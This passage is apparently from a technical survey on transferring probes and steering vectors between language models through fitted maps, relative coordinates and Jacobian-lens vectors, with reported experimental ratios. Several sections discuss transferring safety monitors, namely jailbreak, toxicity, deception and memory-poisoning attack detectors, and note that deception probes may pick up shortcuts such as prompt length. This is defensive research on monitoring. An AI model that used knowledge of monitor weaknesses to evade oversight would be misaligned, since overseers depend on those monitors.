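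An aligned atlas can only find what Gemma-2-2B already represents at layer 20, however, while an SAE trained on Llama can discover features that nobody thought to look for. Users also still have to check the results, since a neuron with the highest score for chess may respond to other things too. For a single known concept, building a native vector takes less work than using an SAE or an atlas. About 150 generated texts were enough to build the native vectors, which steered better at four of the five layers. An atlas makes more sense for searching through thousands of concepts, or for exploring a model without a prepared list of concepts.

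*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one dictionary on the activations of several models together, so that no model's features serve as the standard for the rest. Puri and colleagues object that this takes a lot of compute to train and can reconstruct activations poorly. A 2026 forum post, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, argues that tools like Vitenko's could save effort in the same way as the atlas, because a few well-trained explainers could serve many models if the linear maps are good.

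Using one atlas also takes fewer maps, since connecting ten models to it takes ten, while connecting every pair of them takes 45. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, by Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, criticizes pairwise maps for this growth and for giving no consistent common reference. It instead fits one shared space to all the models at once with a generalized form of Procrustes, though it also reports that strictly preserving lengths and angles is not always best. Such a shared space would still need labels. The atlas's labels all come from Gemma-2-2B, so adding a stronger model to the collection does not add concepts that Gemma-2-2B lacks.

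## Probes and steering vectors compared across three model families

A map that transfers probes well may still transfer steering vectors poorly. Chen and colleagues transferred both, but they tested the probes on Pythia and GPT-2 and the steering vectors on Gemma, so their results can't show which transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker tested both on the same three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, in all six combinations of source and target. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the native probes' above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors, computed as mean differences, kept 44 to 93 percent of the native steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap comes from how the two are scored, and for sentiment a fairer scale removes most of it.

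The 12 cases are the six model pairs for each of two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The truthfulness texts are TruthfulQA questions, which invite popular misconceptions, each followed by a true or false answer. The sentiment texts are 2,000 Yelp reviews. Sadeghi and Becker took the hidden state at the last token of each text, at a layer slightly less than halfway through each model. They fitted ridge maps on the 12,800 neutral texts described earlier, which were whole and halved Wikipedia sentences. They halved sentences only at the end of a word, so the last token belonged to the same word in every model even though the tokenizers differ.

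### Why the best probe is not the best steering vector

A mean difference does not account for how much texts vary within each group. Suppose that texts with a concept differ on average from texts without it by $(3, 1)$, and that within each group the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. Most of the mean difference lies along the first coordinate, where the groups overlap almost completely. Using the mean difference as a probe therefore gives an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The Fisher discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ divides each entry of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives $(0.03, 4)$. This probe gives little weight to the noisy coordinate, and its AUROC is 0.92.

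The discriminant is less suitable for steering because adding it barely changes the first coordinate. If the model's later layers respond to both coordinates, adding the discriminant reproduces only part of the change that the concept normally makes.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for the spread within each group, and a very large one gives the mean difference. The best probes had $\lambda$ close to $\tau$, the average variance per coordinate, and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times $\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. Across ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the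 best probes were in 59 of 60 cases.

How much less steering effect a good probe has than the mean difference depends on the concept and the texts. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment it had 76 to 100 percent, but the probes used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When both used the same texts, the sentiment figure fell to between 22 and 54 percent.

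Gemma is the extreme case. Its own mean differences hardly separate the groups (AUROC 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment), yet they steer the model well.

### Steering at a fixed side effect

A stronger push usually changes the target behavior more, but it also disrupts everything else. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each one changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The side effect is

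$$K = \frac{1}{200} \sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities of the next token without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They steered with each direction at six strengths, then interpolated to find its effect at one fixed value of $K$. This value was the side effect of the target's own mean difference when the added vector was a tenth as long as the hidden state, or a hundredth for Gemma.

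For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive words such as "great" relative to negative ones such as "awful". Either effect can occur without changing the model's answer, so these experiments provide little evidence about longer outputs. Fixing $K$ guarantees equal disruption only on Wikipedia sentences, not on questions or reviews.

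The method is a strict test of transferred vectors. Vitenko could compensate for an inaccurate direction by making the vector longer. Here, lengthening the vector also increases the side effect, so a vector that points partly the wrong way can provide only a smaller push in the right direction.

### Two retention ratios

Let $R_B$ be a probe's AUROC in the target model and $S_B$ a vector's steering effect there. With $M$ as the forward map and $N$ as the reverse map, the shares of native performance that survive transfer are

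$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{R_B(N^\top w_A) - 0.5}{R_B(w_B) - 0.5}, \qquad \rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{S_B(M \Delta\mu_A)}{S_B(\Delta\mu_B)}$$

Each vector follows its own transfer rule, as derived earlier. Subtracting 0.5 means that a transferred probe at chance level scores 0.

For a third concept, "unknown", Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions from PopQA six times, once by always choosing the most likely token and five times with random sampling. The models could reply "I don't know". The researchers counted a question as unknown to a model if none of that model's six answers was correct. They measured steering by how much it increased "I don't know" replies to questions where the model had given a wrong answer but repeated it in at most two of the five samples.

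Qwen's own probe for this concept had an AUROC of 0.945, and the probe from Llama had 0.910, so the probe ratio is $(0.910 - 0.5) / (0.945 - 0.5) = 0.92$. Steering with Qwen's own mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 30.1 percentage points, and steering with the one from Llama raised it by 12.0, so the steering ratio is $12.0 / 30.1 = 0.40$. The table gives both ratios for all pairs, as percentages.

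| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering | Unknown, probe | Unknown, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 | 92 | 40 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 | 92 | 57 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 | 89 | 30 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 | 91 | 40 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 | 95 | 32 |
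| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 | 96 | 79 |

Probe ratios are high for every pair and concept, but steering ratios vary widely. On average, steering vectors kept 75 percent of the native effect for sentiment, 58 percent for truthfulness and 46 percent for "unknown".

Before the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a ratio of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak. By these thresholds, nine of the 12 cases for truthfulness and sentiment are inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio lies between them. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma shows strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering. Two sentiment cases, from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen, show strong sharing for both. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the gap between probes and steering as a tendency. Four of the six model pairs for "unknown" would also count as strong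 sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering, but they had set no hypothesis for that concept in advance.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

AUROC can't exceed 1, and the native probes for truthfulness and sentiment are already at 0.96 to 0.98. Near this ceiling, a large loss of separation between the groups causes only a small loss of AUROC. The standard conversion for normally distributed scores is

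$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $d'$ is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If a native probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and a transferred one 0.89, the transferred probe keeps 85 percent of the above-chance AUROC but only 70 percent of $d'$.

On this scale, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment keep 65 to 79 percent of the native separation, and they exceed the steering ratio in nine of 12 cases, down from 11. The three exceptions all concern sentiment. The average steering ratio for sentiment, 75 percent, lies within the range of the probe ratios, so there is little evidence of a gap for that concept. The "unknown" probes were further from the ceiling and keep 82 to 92 percent of their $d'$, well above nearly all of the steering ratios.

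Another difference in scoring favors steering. The probe ratio subtracts chance, but the steering ratio doesn't subtract the effect of a random push. This should matter little for truthfulness and sentiment, because a random vector is as likely to lower the measure as to raise it. It matters a lot for "unknown", because almost any push makes a model more likely to abandon a low-confidence answer. At the same level of side effect, a random direction raised "I don't know" replies by 7 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 1 in Gemma. Subtracting Qwen's 9 points from both figures in the worked example leaves a gain of 3 points for the transferred vector and 21 for the native one, which reduces the ratio from 40 to about 14 percent. The same correction gives about 17 and 20 percent for the two transfers into Llama. The gap for "unknown" is therefore larger than it appears from the published ratios.

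The labels for "unknown" differ between models because they depend on each model's own answers. Two models agreed only moderately on which questions have a reachable answer, so Llama's mean difference represents a slightly different concept from Qwen's. But this doesn't easily explain the gap, because the transferred probes used the same labels and kept most of their performance.

The 12 cases also amount to fewer than 12 independent observations, because each model appears in four of the six pairs. One odd model therefore affects most of the results. Gemma is an obvious candidate because its mean differences are poor probes.

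### Maps fit concept texts worse than neutral texts

Sadeghi and Becker's maps had an $R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out Wikipedia sentences, but only 0.13 to 0.26 on the concept texts for truthfulness and 0.23 to 0.47 on those for sentiment. Part of the steering loss may therefore come from inaccurate maps rather than from a difference between the models. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to conclude that a pair shares neither probes nor steering vectors only if the $R^2$ on concept texts was at least 0.8 times that on neutral texts. The highest ratio was 0.67, so no pair met this condition.

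The fall in $R^2$ may exaggerate the problem. If a map makes the same error on every review, that error lowers $R^2$, but it cancels when one average is subtracted from another and doesn't change the ranking of the reviews. Errors that vary with the concept are harmful, but $R^2$ doesn't distinguish them from constant errors. $R^2$ also poorly predicts which transfers will work. The maps into Gemma had the highest $R^2$ on neutral text, about 0.70, but steering for truthfulness transferred worst into Gemma. A likely reason is that a few directions account for most of the variance in Gemma's hidden states and are easy to predict.

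Changing the anchor texts is a more direct test. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports this comparison for probes transferred from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows the probes' AUROC in the smaller model.

| Anchor texts | Sentiment | Toxicity | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 movie review texts | 0.966 | 0.596 | 0.523 |
| Chatbot conversations from ToxicChat | 0.871 | 0.902 | 0.941 |

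Movie reviews vary widely in sentiment but little in toxicity, and they contain almost no attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training (jailbreaks). A map fitted on them is therefore poorly determined along the directions these probes need, even between two models of the same family. The anchor texts don't need labels, so fitting a map is a practical way to transfer a monitor. But a map fitted on toxic conversations may transfer a toxicity probe without capturing much else, as with the maps Huang and colleagues fitted on concept texts. Sadeghi and Becker used Wikipedia sentences, which makes their results stronger evidence of a general relation between models but makes their maps less accurate.

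### What happens with the wrong rule or a rotation

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes with the steering rule and with a Procrustes map fitted on the same neutral texts. The table gives the probe ratios as percentages and lists transfers into Gemma separately.

| Method | Into Llama or Qwen (8 cases) | Into Gemma (4 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe rule | 81 to 91 | 86 to 91 |
| Steering rule | 62 to 87 | −10 to 17 |
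| Procrustes | 80 to 95 | 57 to 90 |

A probe transferred into Gemma with the steering rule is nearly useless. The rule produces a displacement in Gemma's space, where displacements for truthfulness or sentiment have large components along noisy directions. The dot product of such a displacement with a hidden state mostly measures that noise, which is also why Gemma's own mean difference is a poor probe.

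Steering with the probe rule fails in the opposite case, when Gemma is the source, with a ratio between −13 and 7 percent, compared with 62 to 81 percent under the steering rule. The probe rule fits a direction in Llama or Qwen to reproduce the scores that the original vector gave in Gemma. Those scores hardly tracked the concept, so reproducing them was not useful. The steering rule did better than the probe rule in all 12 cases.

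The Procrustes map does about as well as the probe rule in 10 of the 12 cases, so a rotation evidently preserves most of the information these probes use. The exceptions are the sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, at 57 and 76 percent, where unequal stretching seems to matter more. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with the Procrustes map. Doing so could show whether the ridge penalty, which turns vectors toward the directions that vary most in Wikipedia text, contributes to the steering loss.

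### How stable is the native yardstick?

A steering ratio also depends on how good the target's own vector is. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. The effects varied from question to question, and many behaviors were hard to steer reliably. Vectors computed from prompts written in seven different ways had different directions for the same behavior but similar effects. A target model therefore has no single correct steering direction, and a transferred vector may differ from the target's own and still work as well.

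Sadeghi and Becker transferred two sentiment vectors into Gemma. The results had cosine similarities of only −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference vector, but kept 72 and 70 percent of that vector's steering effect. Probably much of Gemma's own vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and the transferred vectors matched only the part that affects sentiment. In the other ten cases, the cosine similarity was between 0.53 and 0.81.

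Braun also found that steering was more reliable for behaviors whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Gemma's mean differences work as steering vectors despite very poor separation, so this relationship may hold across behaviors within one model but be a poor way to compare models.

The strength of the native vector also depends on the experimental setup. In the main truthfulness test, each question followed an instruction to interpret it literally and answer only if certain. Without the instruction, the effect of Gemma's own mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19. If a transferred vector's effect had stayed the same, its ratio to the native effect would have nearly tripled, from 53 to about 156 percent for Qwen to Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker ran this control only within models, so the real change is unknown. The native effect also varies with depth.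 In Llama, it was 0.46 for truthfulness at layer 10, 0.33 at layer 14, which they used for transfer, and 0.07 at layer 20.

A ratio above 100 percent may only mean that the native vector was weak. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) transferred vectors between text and images within single models that generate both. In two models, vectors derived from text steered images 10 and 20 percent better on average than vectors derived from images, which the study attributes mostly to the weakness of the image vectors. The native vector was also weak in Chen and colleagues' results for French in Gemma.

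The choice of native vector also matters in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. For sentiment, they also transferred the directions at $\lambda = 10\tau$. These had 79 to 120 percent of the effect of the target's mean difference, more than the transferred mean differences in every pair. But the target's own directions at $10\tau$ were stronger still, at 121 to 142 percent. The mean difference was therefore not the best available baseline, and the high ratios are not evidence that transfer improved anything.

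### Probes transferred between families without a fitted map

The largest of the other recent tests avoids fitting a map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, adapted the relative coordinates of Moschella and colleagues. They joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and described each text by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

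$$r(x) = \big[\angle(g(x), g(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \angle(g(x), g(a_k))\big]$$

With 300 reference texts, every model's state becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's width or depth. A probe trained on one model's lists can then take another model's lists as input. Using all layers also avoids having to choose which ones to match.

The main tests covered six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with a separate group of four for mathematics. For each target, the source probe was the one that had worked best on the other labelled models. Averaged over datasets, the transferred probes kept 91 percent of the native probes' above-chance AUROC for identifying the correct option in a multiple-choice question, 85 percent for detecting unsafe outputs and 88 percent for predicting whether a solution to a math problem would be right. The native probes also used angles. Ordinary probes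 performed at chance when moved without conversion between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width.

Rotation preserves angles but uneven stretching changes them, so the method's success is consistent with the Procrustes map's good results in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. But the reference texts came from the same dataset as the test examples, which makes the method closer to fitting a map on unlabelled concept texts than on neutral ones. When the dataset changed along with the model, the AUROC for unsafe outputs was 80 percent in one direction and 65 percent in the other.

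The averages also hide some failures. On the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 89.1 percent for native probes to 73.1 percent for transferred ones, which kept only 59 percent of the native probes' margin above chance. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, where every transferred probe scored near chance although a native probe worked well. Transfer was generally worse into models that answered fewer TruthfulQA questions correctly, and Llama-3.2-3B answered the fewest. The correct option is the same for every model, so success on this task may depend largely on whether both models know the answer.

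When probes for mathematics were transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the original group, their AUROC was 52 percent, compared with about 79 percent for a probe trained on that model. The model's hidden states therefore contained the information, but the transferred probes couldn't detect it. Probes for multiple-choice questions transferred well to the same model, so the successful transfer of one probe doesn't guarantee that another will transfer.

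### Other probe transfers between families

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their network predicts each target layer from an input-dependent weighted mixture of source layers and adds a small nonlinear step. With these maps, hallucination probes reached an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69, depending on which model was larger, compared with 0.59 to 0.61 for linear regression between layers at the same relative depth. Without the native AUROC, these figures don't show how much was lost in transfer.

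The small number of anchor texts is a likely weakness. Sudakov and colleagues had only 1,030 conversations for training and validation, and took one hidden state per layer from each prompt. Even Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so there were too few pairs for ordinary regression to determine the map. Sadeghi and Becker had 12 times as many texts, but they also used different concepts and models, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to the amount of data.

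*Rift* (2026) reports the highest scores for a safety-related concept. Its deception probes, which also used relative coordinates, transferred between three model families with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.98. However, deceptive and honest prompts can differ in length and structure, and a probe may detect those differences instead of deception. Transfer between families became more fragile when the study controlled for length, and the question remained unresolved for one family, Phi-3. A high AUROC after transfer can't rule out such shortcuts, because two models may represent prompt length as consistently as deception.

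Procrustes maps gave mixed results elsewhere. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that plant harmful instructions in an AI agent's memory. Transferred probes for detecting these attacks reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85 across almost all model pairs, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for native probes. This small loss is more convincing than it would be if the native probes scored 0.98, close to the ceiling. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compared scores for how much individual attention heads reflect truthfulness in Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.10 before Procrustes alignment, which raised it, but not to the level found between models of the same family. A single attention head writes only part of what a layer adds to the hidden state, and two models may divide the same information differently among their heads even if their complete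 hidden states are easy to align.

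## Maps fitted on concept directions instead of activations

The maps in the earlier sections are fitted on pairs of hidden states that two models produce for the same text. One can also fit a map on pairs of directions, by finding the direction in each model for each of thousands of words, such as "elephant". Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did this with directions defined by their effect on a model's output. With a rotation fitted on 6,000 words, they could make one language model say a word by adding another model's direction for it, even when the word was not among the 6,000. But maps fitted on activations did slightly better between language models, and the output-based directions transferred clearly better only into a model that reads images.

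### The direction that makes a model say "elephant"

A language model's last step scores every token in its vocabulary. Apart from a final normalization, each score is the dot product of the last hidden state with a fixed vector for that token, called its unembedding vector. The unembedding vector for "elephant" is therefore a probe on the last layer. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which converts this probe into one for an earlier layer.

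A Jacobian is a table of how much each coordinate of the last hidden state changes when one nudges each coordinate of an earlier one. The table differs from text to text, so the method averages it over many texts and token positions. A nudge at one token also affects later tokens, so Murphy and Brostow add up the effects from that position onward:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p' \ge p} \frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Big], \qquad v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

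Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, $L$ is the last layer, and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$. The vector $v_t$ is the token's J-lens vector. On average, adding a small vector in this direction to the hidden state raises the score of $t$, at the current and later positions, more than adding a vector of the same length in any other direction.

For example, let

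$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Pushing the earlier state by 0.1 along its second coordinate changes the last state by $(0.2, 0.1)$ and raises the word's score by 0.3. The same push along the first coordinate raises the score by only 0.1.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. Averaging is harmless for very small changes to a hidden state, because their effects add up, but steering uses large changes. Murphy and Brostow therefore first steered 19 language models with their own J-lens vectors, each scaled to the length of a typical hidden state. Steering halfway through the network made the intended word the most likely of 1,500 candidates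 for 92 to 100 percent of words in 18 of the models. In Qwen3-8B, it worked for 52 percent of words, rising to 98.7 percent at a later layer. Early layers are harder. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the lens becomes less accurate the further a layer is from the output.

### Words as anchors

Mikolov and colleagues used words as anchors in 2013, and later work applied the idea to steering. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) describes using a linear map between models' word embeddings to transfer a steering matrix from one model to another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that a map between unembedding vectors can transfer steering vectors within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) describes fitting such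 a map on 100,000 tokens.

Models from different families split words into tokens differently, which leaves fewer anchors. Murphy and Brostow needed words that are a single token in all five of their model families, and 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words qualified. However, the two models don't have to be run on the same texts, because each J-lens vector summarizes one model's behavior over many passages. The choice of passages also matters little, since replacing Wikipedia text with general web text changed one model's agreement with the others by at most 0.02.

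Each map was fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others. At a source width of 4,096, that is only about 1.5 training pairs per coordinate. By the formula given earlier, ordinary least squares would have about three times the error of the best possible map, so it makes sense to restrict the map to a rotation or penalize large coefficients.

No test word shared a stem with a word used for fitting, so no map was fitted on "walked" and then tested on "walking". The fitting words could still include ones related in meaning, such as "puppy" when the test word was "dog", so the experiment mostly shows that a map can interpolate between concepts used for fitting.

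### How similarly models arrange their words

Before fitting any map, Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Within each model, they computed the cosine similarity between the J-lens vectors for every pair of 1,456 words. They then compared these tables of similarities across families with debiased CKA, a score that is 1 when two tables are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated.

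The average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 with shuffled words. Much of this agreement comes from the output vocabulary. Unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64, and J-lens vectors from models with trained unembeddings but random layers scored 0.57. Word co-occurrence statistics explained less of the agreement, since the late-layer score was still 0.72 after the researchers removed what these statistics could predict.

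Activations agreed about as well. For each word, Murphy and Brostow averaged the last token's hidden state over text snippets ending in that word. The resulting tables scored 0.76, or 0.88 with extreme values clipped.

### Steering with words left out of the fit

The steering test used 17 of the models in 56 ordered pairs, each made up of two similarly sized models from different families. Murphy and Brostow mapped a test word's J-lens vector into the receiver, scaled it to the typical length of the receiver's hidden states, and added it at nearly every token of 16 prompts.

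In late layers, the rotated vectors made the intended word the top choice among 2,500 candidates in 97 to 99.5 percent of cases, depending on model size, compared with 95 percent for the receiver's own vectors. Such a strong push toward a single word nearly always succeeds, so this score can't be used to tell a good map from a very good one.

A vector's effects on other words are more informative. Pushing a model toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely and have little effect on most other words. The researchers measured how each push changed the log-probability of 2,499 other words, and subtracted the average change for each steering word and for each affected word. They correlated the results with those of the receiver's own vector. A vector with no effect scores about zero on this measure but could have scored close to 1 in Bello and colleagues' comparison.

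| Map from source to receiver | Correlation, middle layers | Correlation, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after evening out each model's variances | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ridge regression between unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

Murphy and Brostow emphasize that the rotation recovers 92 percent of the best linear map's performance. That figure is the ratio of two correlations, 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for the best linear map, which itself does worse than the receiver's own vector. The unembedding result is not strictly comparable with the others because it was measured against the receiver's own unembedding vector.

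Among maps fitted on activations, a rotation scored 0.81 and ridge regression scored 0.89. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that J-lens vectors transfer better between language models.

### Why a rotation comes so close

J-lens vectors are probes by construction, so a map between them follows the probe rule. Ridge regression fitted on them would therefore be the wrong map for a mean difference, which is a displacement, even if it mapped every J-lens vector perfectly. A rotation doesn't have this problem because it maps probes and displacements the same way.

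Normalization explains part of the rotation's success. Once the gains are folded into the next layer's weights, stretching a model's hidden space changes what the model computes, and no adjustment elsewhere can compensate. The angles between its J-lens vectors are therefore a real property of the model, but normalization doesn't force two models to have the same angles. When Murphy and Brostow trained small image classifiers without the usual normalization, the rotation did no worse relative to ridge regression. They suggest that the models have similar angles because they learn the same relations among concepts from the same world, but they haven't tested this.

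They transferred mean-difference vectors for seven personality traits between four chat models, using a rotation fitted on the activations for 6,000 words. The fit excluded the words for those traits. Over 12 ordered pairs, the transferred vectors had on average 57 percent of the native vectors' effect, with a 95 percent interval of 38 to 78. Sadeghi and Becker's vectors for truthfulness kept a similar share, 58 percent, although the two experiments measured steering differently. A map fitted on single words can thus transfer a behavior that none of those words describes, but this result is about activations, not J-lens vectors.

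### Image readers, generators and classifiers

The same method works on models that handle images. Qwen3-VL cuts a picture into patches, encodes each as a hidden state, and passes these to a language model that answers questions. Murphy and Brostow traced how the patches affect the answer, which gave them a J-lens vector for each word inside the vision encoder. They then subtracted the "dog" vector from the "elephant" vector in Llama-3.1-8B, rotated the result into the vision encoder's space, and added it to the patches of a dog photo. Qwen3-VL answered that it saw an elephant. When they changed only one half of a picture with two dogs, Qwen3-VL reported the new animal only in that half in 92 percent of tests.

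The other receivers were SDXL, which generates images from text, and 19 classifiers that assign photos to 1,000 numbered categories and never see text.

| Receiver and measure | Receiver's own vector | Ridge regression | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, names the new object | 99% | 84% | 87% |
| SDXL, draws the new object | 89% | 66% | 55% |
| Image classifiers, rise in the category's log-odds | 13.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
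| Language models steered from classifiers, rise in log-odds | 15.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Random directions and shuffled maps succeeded in under 1 percent of tests in Qwen3-VL and SDXL, and shuffled maps had almost no effect on the classifiers. Transfer went in the right direction both ways for all 437 pairings of a classifier and a language model, so the agreement between them is real. But the transferred effect was 20 to 23 percent as large as the native one, and two thirds of the transferred effect applied equally to closely related categories. This fits the argument in *Back Into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 critique of the Platonic representation hypothesis, that vision and language models agree mostly at a coarse level.

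Agreement also depends on how a model was trained. Image encoders trained without labels, with only a linear classifier added afterwards, had activations that agreed with those of language models. But their J-lens vectors agreed less with those of language models than the J-lens vectors of the same encoders with random weights did.

### Why output directions might align better than activations

Two models trained on similar text have to produce the same words in similar contexts, and those words give them a common reference point. A hidden state also contains other things the model computes, and a few high-variance directions can dominate a map fitted on it. Ostrow and colleagues show that the J-lens favors directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts and token positions, even when those directions account for little of the variance. They tested this theory only on toy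 models.

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* gives a related explanation of why Jacobians work better than regression for reading one model's hidden states. Regression captures everything that tends to accompany a concept, such as stadiums when the concept is basketball, while a Jacobian measures the effect of slightly increasing that concept alone.

This distinction may be less sharp than it appears. Yan and colleagues prove that if hidden states were normally distributed, the average Jacobian would equal the matrix that regression gives. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states have extreme outliers, so the equality can fail badly.

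In the experiments, concept directions have an advantage where activations describe a concept poorly. With the same 512 words for fitting, rotated J-lens vectors made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 80 percent of tests, compared with 41 percent for rotated activations. The activations came from whole photos whose captions mention the word, and these photos also show many other things. When Murphy and Brostow refitted both maps on 155 object categories and took the activations from crops showing one object each, the gap narrowed, with rates of 58 and 47 percent. In SDXL, the two kinds of map did about equally well, at 55 and 51 percent.

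For the classifiers, rotated activations kept a larger share of the native effect than J-lens vectors did, with 26 percent kept into classifiers and 44 percent in the other direction. But the native activation vectors were much weaker. In absolute terms, rotated activations raised the log-odds by about 2.5 and 3.0, slightly less than the 3.1 for J-lens vectors in both directions.

### Concepts without a word, and words the models share

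A J-lens vector exists only for a single token that a model can output. The vector for "refuse" makes a model more likely to write that word, which is different from refusing a request. Murphy and Brostow tested J-lens transfer only on words and on object or action categories, so their results don't show whether a map fitted on these vectors could transfer refusal or sycophancy between models.

Some concepts may be missing only because the vocabulary has no token for them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a replication of the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B in which Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared on ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at working out the context. The review suggests that English-language models have similar concepts that no single token expresses. These findings are preliminary.

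Shared vocabulary may also make the agreement look more general than it is. The language models all learned from large amounts of English, and the test words are common enough to be single tokens in every family. After a rotation, even GloVe vectors, which record only which words occur near each other, made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 51 percent of tests. J-lens vectors did much better, so word statistics are only part of the explanation.

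*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studies models with less vocabulary in common. It reports that a rotation fitted on translated sentences could transfer facts, such as which city is a country's capital, from an English model to separately trained French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models. A rotation can therefore work without a common vocabulary. However, this one was fitted on activations rather than concept directions, and the translations supplied the pairing that shared words would otherwise provide.

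Models with the same vocabulary can exchange information without a fitted map. *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes information from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B as a list of weights on J-lens vectors, and the smaller model rebuilds the message from its own vectors for the same tokens. The system had the highest average score of the methods compared on seven benchmarks, but it also uses a second channel, so that score doesn't measure how well the J-lens part works alone.

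Murphy and Brostow acknowledge that the lens is a first-order average, that their main tests used base models and single-token words, and that the maps recover only part of the native effect. Their paper dates from November 2026, and no one appears to have published a reply or an independent replication of the transfer results.

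## Replacing a model's whole hidden state with a translated one

Replacing a model's hidden state with a translated one requires a more accurate map than steering does, because the map must be accurate along every direction that the later layers use. Within a model family, Chen and colleagues' hybrid models still predicted text, though at a higher loss. In other experiments, replacing states in the middle of a model mostly ruined its answers, in one case even with a map whose $R^2$ was 0.88. Replacement worked better at the very end of the model, where only the output head uses the state.

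### A close fit that ruins the answers

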